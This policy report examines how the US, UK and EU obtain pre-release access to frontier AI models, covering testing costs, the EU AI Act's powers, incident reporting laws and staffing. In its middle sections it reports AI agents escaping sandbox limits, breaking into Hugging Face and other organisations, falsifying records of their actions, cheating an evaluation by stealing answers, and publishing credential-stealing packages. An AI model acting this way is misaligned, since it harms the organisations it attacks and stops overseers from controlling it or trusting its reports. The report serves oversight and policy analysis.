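Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a second route to access, with security agencies in charge. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework. The process is for measuring models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, has only a consulting role. The order states that these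 provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The government may have access for "up to 30 days" before the company releases the model to trusted partners. This is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period before general release may be longer, because trusted partners receive a model before the public does. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the order, read literally, does not cover a model that could help to design a pathogen but is poor at cyber attacks. CAISSI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

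The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Secrecy makes this worse because academics cannot criticise a benchmark they have not seen. The order does allow agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could know how the government rates its model when the UK Parliament and most of Congress do not.

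### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, which left other developers and allied governments without knowledge of them.

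Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework from people briefed at the meetings. They said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which would involve officials from several parts of the administration, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit who could use them and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the public but leaves less time to fix problems.

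The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. Two days later Fortune (2026) quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release in a joint letter, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that the dispute also reached the courts. The White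 House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There are reasonable arguments for keeping the benchmarks secret. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what American agencies consider dangerous. These arguments do not apply to the rules on how long a test lasts, who takes part or what a company must hand over. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but does not require secrecy for the framework. The only explanation an official gave Axios was that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified.

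Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much the companies shaped the rules. The three developers who commented on the draft may have corrected technical mistakes, or they may have narrowed the testers' access. Outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final text because they have neither.

### Late and refused access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes this to the Financial Times, along with the claim that comparable American organisations did get access. Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first major model to launch without the institute getting access beforehand. The British government did not criticise the company. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports a Cabinet Office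 spokesperson as saying that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing, and the known facts are consistent with several explanations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that only selected American organisations could use the model. But the same was true of Mythos 5, which AISI had tested. Weeks earlier, the institute had published an account of unauthorised actions by AI agents in its tests, most of them by Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations, which may have included those of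 Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may also have withheld the model because AISI had published unwelcome findings, though no evidence of this has emerged.

A regulator can treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news only when the silence has few innocent explanations, and this refusal had several. A testing body that does not know why it lost access may also become more cautious about publishing, even if the company did not intend to punish it.

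Later that month, the American government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The stated reason was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House reversed its decision in October, as Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph. Narayan, the British AI minister, then said that AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

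So Britain needs the consent of the companies and, at least at times, of their government. A good relationship with Anthropic's engineers does not protect Britain against a decision by the US government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that no British strategy should count on AISI for more than two years, because the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal suggests he was too pessimistic in the short run, but the problem he identified remains because the US government could change its position again.

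Other governments have waited longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Mythos 5.1 was out, and ENISA did not have it. Late access still lets defenders look for weaknesses that the model might exploit, but it gives the agency no chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

The American government has more ways to obtain consent. In June, according to an Axios source on the company's side, Anthropic had completed pre-release testing of Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, and had explicit approval to release it. The White House then sent a letter placing both models under export controls, and users lost access to Fable within hours. The controls on Fable ended in July. IT Pro reported that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to resolve the dispute.

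The episode makes "voluntary" a poor description of the American government's access to models. A company that may lose its foreign customers overnight has a strong reason to cooperate with testers, even though no law requires it. But passing the tests did not protect Anthropic from the controls. If officials can approve a model and then block it without explaining the threat, a company gains less from being tested and may prefer to negotiate directly with the White House.

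### Who pays for a test, and how much it costs

A government that tests a closed model on the developer's computers does not need to buy its own, but the company may be able to see the test questions, learn what worries the testers and fix only those faults. Anthropic keeps all traffic from commercial customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Government agreements can set different terms, and testing in classified facilities can keep the company from seeing the questions at all.

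Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2025 account mentions who paid for the queries. The cost can be considerable. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word, and the cost of a test is roughly

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token.

If a government gives a model 200 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt, the test uses 20 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, it costs $200,000, or $2 million with ten times as many tokens per attempt. Agents use tokens this quickly because they have to reread much of their earlier work at every step.

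Actual prices differ for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). Forrester lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at their launch in June 2026. If nine tokens in ten are input, the average price is $14 per million. The table applies this average to the same 200 tasks.

| Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Cost at $10 per million | Cost at June 2026 prices |
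|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| 59 | 10 million | $1.18 million | $1.65 million |
| 10 | 100 million | $2 million | $2.8 million |
| 59 | 100 million | $11.8 million | $16.5 million |

The figure of 59 attempts reflects the difficulty of detecting rare successes, which matter because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. If a model can complete a dangerous task one time in twenty, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, and the testers may conclude that the model lacks the ability. They need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

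These are list prices for queries alone. Discounts for rereading the same text can reduce the bill substantially, and Anthropic charged less for Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as its successors. Governments must also pay people to write the tasks, build secure facilities and check the results. Labour can be a large part of the total. OpenAI, for example, reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards.

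CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News. One $2.8 million test would take 28% of CAISI's annual budget and about 3.5% of AISI's. Forty tests at $280,000 each would cost $11.2 million, more than CAISI receives in a year. Its 40-odd evaluations took longer than a year, but the comparison suggests that most were much smaller than the $280,000 example, or that companies supplied the queries free or at a discount.

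When government testers rely on free queries, a company can make its model look safer without falsifying anything. It can offer enough tokens for ten attempts instead of 59, or limit how many queries the testers may send in a day. The results will be accurate but will understate what the model can do. Testers can guard against this by publishing the number of attempts and tokens alongside each result, or by keeping enough money to pay for more when a company's allowance runs out.

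### Public and donated computers

Britain has spent more on independence from AI companies. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. It also has priority use of the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, and of a planned public exascale machine that will be considerably more powerful. The whole computing programme is worth £1.5 billion, but the institute shares it with other researchers.

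On public computers, AISI can examine an open model's internal computations, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and run as many attempts as time allows, all without asking a company's approval or showing anyone the test questions. Stein and colleagues recommend developing tests on open models and then transferring them to closed ones, which saves scarce access for the final measurement. Open models are also becoming better substitutes because they now trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can therefore learn a good deal from white-box research on an open model about what closed models could do earlier in the year, but less about the safeguards on the latest closed model, which its developer builds itself.

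The United States has relied more on donations for its public research computing. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to give academics computing power that only companies could otherwise afford. Federal agencies contributed supercomputers. Nvidia pledged about $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects including AI safety and evaluations.

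The pilot serves university researchers rather than CAISSI, but governments draw on those researchers for methods and second opinions. Researchers can use donated supercomputer time to study any open model. Credits for a company's own model are more restrictive because they pay for black-box queries to that model, and a researcher who uses them to publish a result that embarrasses the company has to ask the same company for more credits.

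## Legal powers to demand information and test models

Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU have had to answer the EU AI Office's questions and open the model to its testers or risk a fine, so the office does not have to rely on their goodwill. They can no longer freely decline a test, as Anthropic could when it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. They also risk a fine if their answers are false or incomplete, so what they tell officials is not quite what economists call "cheap talk", where a false statement carries no direct penalty.

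### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act sets out the powers over general-purpose models in Article 91 (documents), Article 92 (evaluations) and Article 93 (corrective measures), and the fines in Article 101. Some of these powers depend on "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example through cyber attacks or loss of human control.

| Article | Power | Condition |
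|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The office is assessing whether the company complies with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to it | The documents do not settle whether the company complies, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that the company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
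| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the Act's rules or failed to comply with a request |

The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing one, as Stan notes. To check compliance, the office must ask for documents and find them insufficient before it can evaluate a model. It can skip that step to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it.

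Article 92 doesn't specify how much access testers should get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, model weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can use. It sets the deadline and can specify how fast the model must respond, so a company can't stall a test with a slow connection. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which should prevent the company from learning the test questions. On paper, this goes well beyond the access that OpenAI and Anthropic described giving the British and American testers in 2025. The access must still suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would have to justify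 asking for weights.

The same regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an outside expert has had with the company or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months when judging the expert's independence. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because so few people can test a frontier model and many of them have worked for a developer. The company can object to the choice of expert.

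Companies do not need approval to release a model. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. Fines take longer because the company first receives preliminary findings and then has at least 21 days to reply.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed most obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, but it did not delay any of this. The Commission's online edition marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none of them are in Article 92. The implementing regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the detailed rules on access took effect a week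 after the power itself.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes companies' duties in general terms, such as requiring developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detailed ways to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others, and the Commission approved it. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

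*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that the Commission will concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the code, and has promised them "increased trust". Companies that have not signed must show another way that they comply. Checking against the code saves work for a small office, which can compare a company's conduct with a published list of commitments. But under the code, each company writes its own safety framework and decides, with reasons, how much risk is acceptable. An official who checks only whether OpenAI followed its own framework therefore accepts much of OpenAI's view of the risk.

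### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, just before the office could enforce the rules. OpenAI had lowered some of its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work without access to the internet or to one another. According to LawAI, they got around both restrictions, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and some falsified the records of what they had done. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that they were trying to cheat in the evaluation by stealing the answers.

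Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of this from a company's blog was only partly right. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Members of the European Parliament apparently learned of the OpenAI breach only when it became public.

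In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, on 4 September. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government assessed the breach's implications for Britain's AI safety framework, what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. She also asked what ministers had discussed with developers about preventing models from bypassing controls, how confident they were in the companies' own tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Britain has no equivalent of Article 91, so a minister who wanted OpenAI's internal records of the breach to answer these questions would have had to ask the company for them.

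The Commission could go further. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Mätzler reports that the first round of requests, in August, included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

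In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. But by early December, the only publicly known uses of the new powers were requests for information.

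The Act may not cover the breach. It generally exempts research and testing before a model is released, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption applies to the incident. The model mainly responsible was internal, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. LawAI replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. It adds that some lawyers think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the rules can't be enforced until it launches.

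The dispute matters beyond this case because companies increasingly use unreleased models internally. If the courts accept the narrow reading, a company could keep its most capable model in-house, and the AI Office would have no more right to examine it than AISI has.

### Duties to report incidents

A regulator can only request documents about an incident it has heard of. The AI Act therefore requires developers to report some incidents without being asked, as do California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

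| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | State government, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | In the Act, "without undue delay"; in the code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
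| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The short deadlines are of limited use because each law covers only certain incidents. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. The breach of Hugging Face may not qualify, since nobody was hurt and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither binds a court.

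California's definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if this causes death or injury. It must also report catastrophes with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer must report that a model deceived it only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer judges whether it does. LawAI concludes that the law will often not cover an agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company.

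The reports that California does receive can be brief. According to LawAI, a developer only has to say when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in internal use, with a "short and plain" description. The law does not let the emergency office demand a follow-up. The largest developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report.

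California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend changes. LawAI proposes that developers report observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also proposes requiring developers to run proper detection procedures, so that they don't benefit from failing to notice such events, and giving the state the power to demand records and testimony.

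In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office, and suggests that uncertainty over what counts as a reportable incident may be part of the reason. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not yet punish breaches.

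In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

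None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to inform Australia, even though the victim was part of the Australian government. The AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with foreign authorities, but that helps only if the company has reported the incident to the EU. The right remedy also depends on when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, the news would have come months earlier under a deadline like New York's. If it discovered the breach much later, only better monitoring of its agents would have helped.

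### The companies' objections

Companies accept some of these duties but want limits on them. When Google signed the code in 2025, it warned that requirements that expose trade secrets or slow approvals could harm Europe's competitiveness. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Trade secrets are a real concern because details of how a company trained a model could save a competitor a great deal of money. The Commission's regulation partly addresses this by requiring outside experts to keep secrets and maintain proper security. If a case leads to proceedings, the Commission must also protect business secrets in its files. The remaining danger is that the same few experts work for several companies and cannot forget what they have learned. Strict rules on what experts may do afterwards would reduce this danger but also make the work less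 attractive.

A stronger objection is that every additional copy of the model weights is another target for thieves. The Commission can avoid making a copy by demanding access to the machines that already host the model, so that its testers work on the weights there. Switching off the logs is harder to reconcile with security, since a company relies on them to spot an intruder or a dishonest insider. The regulation allows logging to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A possible compromise would be to keep the logs but give the Commission the only key to them.

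Companies can also fairly complain about the burden of several reporting systems with different definitions and deadlines. This is a reason to harmonise the rules more than to weaken them, and OpenAI has called for common global standards on incident reporting. Extra reports also take up the regulator's time. To encourage companies to report despite the burden, LawAI suggests that the AI Office promise to treat those that disclose every incident as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. But a careless company could then escape punishment by disclosing its incidents.

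### Forty people

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates advanced models, perhaps because the figure is from a different date or covers only some of the posts. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people.

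Earlier growth was slower than planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total staff at more than 125 in 2025, with another 35 due by the end of that year, which would have made at least 160. The staff also have to enforce the rules for AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

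Outside evaluators fill some of the gap. The office issued a €9.08 million tender for technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six parts each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider effects on society. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the weapons contract and will supply benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, a member of the group, had already won a similar contract from CAISSI (SecureBio, 2026), so European and American officials partly depend on the same specialists. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, also sits on the Scientific Panel.

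The six contracts average about €1.5 million each, less than the $2.8 million a single large test could cost at June 2026 prices, although the Commission may not have to pay list prices when it demands access by law. The contractors also need access to the models, and The Next Web reported in July that the office and its evaluators had struggled for months to get it for some of them, including Mythos. The office has been able to compel access since August, but it would still need people who know which version to ask for and can recognise when a company has given them a weaker one.

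Staff affect a company's incentives as well as the quality of tests, because they change the chance that the office discovers a withheld result. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year considers withholding a worrying result, for which the maximum fine is €600 million. If the office has a 5% chance of finding out, the expected fine is €30 million, or about 13 hours of revenue, and the company may well prefer that to delaying a product by a month. If the chance is 50%, the expected fine is €300 million, or more than five days of revenue. A withdrawal of the model or a public scandal would cost the company much more, but these also depend on somebody finding out.

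The office can improve its odds of finding unreported results without testing any models itself. It can interview a company's employees during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential whistleblower channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer can tell officials that a company ran 20 evaluations and reported five, which the office could hardly have discovered from the documents. Even a small staff can follow up such a tip, because it identifies the missing results and the law lets the office demand them.

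More staff would not help if the Commission were reluctant to act on what they found. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises reporting by The New York Times that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more firmly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. The companies most affected are American, so the Commission has to consider how the US government would react to a large fine or a recall, however strong the evidence.

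## Company staff who work inside government

The EU AI Office can demand a list of every evaluation a company has run, but this power is useful only if its staff think to use it and can tell when a list looks too short. People who have worked at a frontier company are more likely to do both. Many of them also have friends at the company, and some own shares in it or hope to return.

Such people can enter government by four routes, which differ mainly in who pays them and whether they have another job to return to.

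| Route | Who pays | Outside tie while in government | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment, a temporary posting during which another organisation remains the employer | Often the home organisation | A job to return to | Staff of an AI consultancy and a think tank in Britain's technology department |
| Permanent hire | Government | Sometimes shares from the old job | Two technical leaders at AISI, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
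| Short-term expert appointment | Government, or the home organisation if the expert waives pay | Usually a main job elsewhere | Independent experts whom the EU AI Office can appoint to evaluate a model |
| Unpaid advice | Nobody, or the adviser's main employer | A main job or investments | The US president's science advisory council |

Public accounts of AISI and CAISI mention former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no one on secondment from those companies. These accounts mostly cover leaders and could easily miss a junior engineer on loan, so they are only weak evidence that secondments from frontier companies are rare. For the EU AI Office, the clearest evidence concerns two groups of outsiders, the contractors who help with testing and the members of its Scientific Panel.

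Unpaid advisers can have influence at levels well above the testing bodies. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been President Trump's leading AI adviser, left the White House in 2026 to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). ABC News reported that Trump has since commissioned a report on AI's risks from the council.

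### AISI's recruits from companies

Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). From August 2025 she also advised the prime minister, then Keir Starmer, dividing her time between Downing Street and the institute. When she became vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office also named her security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. A former OpenAI employee has therefore helped lead the body that tests OpenAI's models while advising the prime minister on how Britain can benefit from AI.

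Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, co-led a team at Google Brain and then led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When the institute's predecessor began hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit doubted that it would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", according to a UK government progress report. Irving joined in April 2024. Chris Summerfield, the research director, came from the University of Oxford. The institute has more than 100 technical staff. According to one of its job adverts, they include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among the institute's successes, since the institute pays less than the private sector.

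*Why I joined AISI* explains that Irving moved to government because safety research was progressing too slowly for the pace of AI and very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. Irving thinks that most people at the companies mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. Irving was also uneasy that safety research inside a company can speed up AI as well as make it safer. So someone from a frontier company can be quite critical of its incentives, and those who leave for government may be more critical than those who stay. But trust in former colleagues' good intentions could also make an official too ready to believe them. The essay is partly a recruitment advert, so it is limited evidence of how Irving handles such a conflict.

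People with government experience have run AISI, while people from companies have led much of its science. Oliver Ilott, a founding director, had worked in the prime minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, who took over in August 2026, is a technology entrepreneur who helped set up the institute as a government adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

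This arrangement puts someone with no shares in a frontier company, and no friendships there, above the technical staff, but it doesn't remove every reason to favour the industry. In an earlier part-time government post, de Zoete's job was to attract investment and help British technology companies grow, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*.

### Secondees in Britain's technology department

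The best-documented British secondments were to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI until July 2026. None is known to have been to AISI itself, and the organisations that lent the staff don't build frontier models. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an article on the news site openDemocracy, reported the secondments.

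Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice, lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, during the 2024 election campaign. Labour declared the employee's work, one day a week for two months, as a donation worth £36,000, which openDemocracy calculated to be about £600 an hour. After Labour won and Kyle took over DSIT, Faculty sent a mid-level employee there for four months, and the government would not describe the work. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from other departments. There is no evidence that the secondment helped it win them.

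The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, paid for its adviser Tom Westgarth to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. He worked on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's blueprint for AI policy. Shone reports that Westgarth claimed a key role in drafting the plan, but the LinkedIn passage openDemocracy quotes describes advice on "delivering" it. The institute replied that Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time.

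Laura Gilbert's case shows how hard it can be to tell whom a secondee works for. Gilbert ran the government's Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for public services, and left at the start of 2025. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute then hired Gilbert and sent her straight back to the same job, which it called a potential loophole in rules meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues. Gilbert said the secondment was for a short handover and came from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation founded by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. A biography published by the industry group OpenUK, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, names the Ellison Institute as Gilbert's employer, with one day a week on loan to DSIT and another to the Tony Blair Institute. Officials whom Gilbert advised might reasonably have wondered which of the three organisations'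 interests to take into account.

A government spokesperson said that ministers "make no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that the usual ethics rules apply to secondees. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, called the secondments a further sign that large technology companies were shaping British policy for their own benefit. The reporting supports only the narrower conclusion that organisations with a commercial or political interest in the spread of AI paid for people who worked on policy to spread it. That could affect oversight indirectly, through the priorities of the department that funded AISI, but nothing suggests that any of these people influenced a test of a frontier model.

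### Who can enter the American government, and on whose pay

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) examines how the federal government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis. Most of these specialists work outside the government, many of them at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The report compares three kinds of appointment that avoid the normal competitive hiring process but still routinely take three to six months.

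| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to staff of a for-profit company | No | Yes | Usually |
| Who can pay | Government, the lender, or both | Government, or the outside employer if the expert waives government pay | Government |
| Main limit on the work | No supervision of federal employees | No supervision, no final policy decisions, and no work that regular employees do | Depends on the category |
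| Longest stay | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | Unlimited for irregular work, two years for more than half-time work | From 60 days a year to four years, depending on the category |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is the closest American equivalent to a secondment scheme. It lets universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres lend employees who have worked for them for at least 90 days. For-profit companies are ineligible, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which combine profit with a stated social purpose. OpenAI's position is unclear because it has both nonprofit and for-profit parts.

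Nonprofits that test models, such as METR, can probably lend staff under the Act. They can pay the whole salary, and a charitable foundation can reimburse them. The Act stops frontier companies from paying staff who work inside government, but other organisations with strong views on AI policy can still do so. The lender can end the loan at any time, so a nonprofit that disliked its employee's work at CAISI could recall the employee.

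A federal agency can appoint an expert or consultant from any employer, but the appointee can't do the work of regular employees. CAISSI's regular employees test models, so it can't use these appointments just to get more testers. Government pay for an expert is capped at about $163,000 a year at 2025 rates, but an expert who waives it can keep drawing a company salary. Anthropic can't lend CAISSI an engineer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but it could in principle keep paying an engineer who advised CAISSI as an unpaid expert. The usual conflict-of-interest rules would still apply and should keep the engineer from working on Anthropic's models while at CAISSI.

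Agencies don't always choose unpaid experts carefully. An audit cited by LawAI found that the Federal Trade Commission, which had nine unpaid experts and consultants in the 2021 financial year, had no documented process for identifying and recruiting candidates. If an agency finds its experts through personal contacts, a few well-connected companies are likely to supply most of them.

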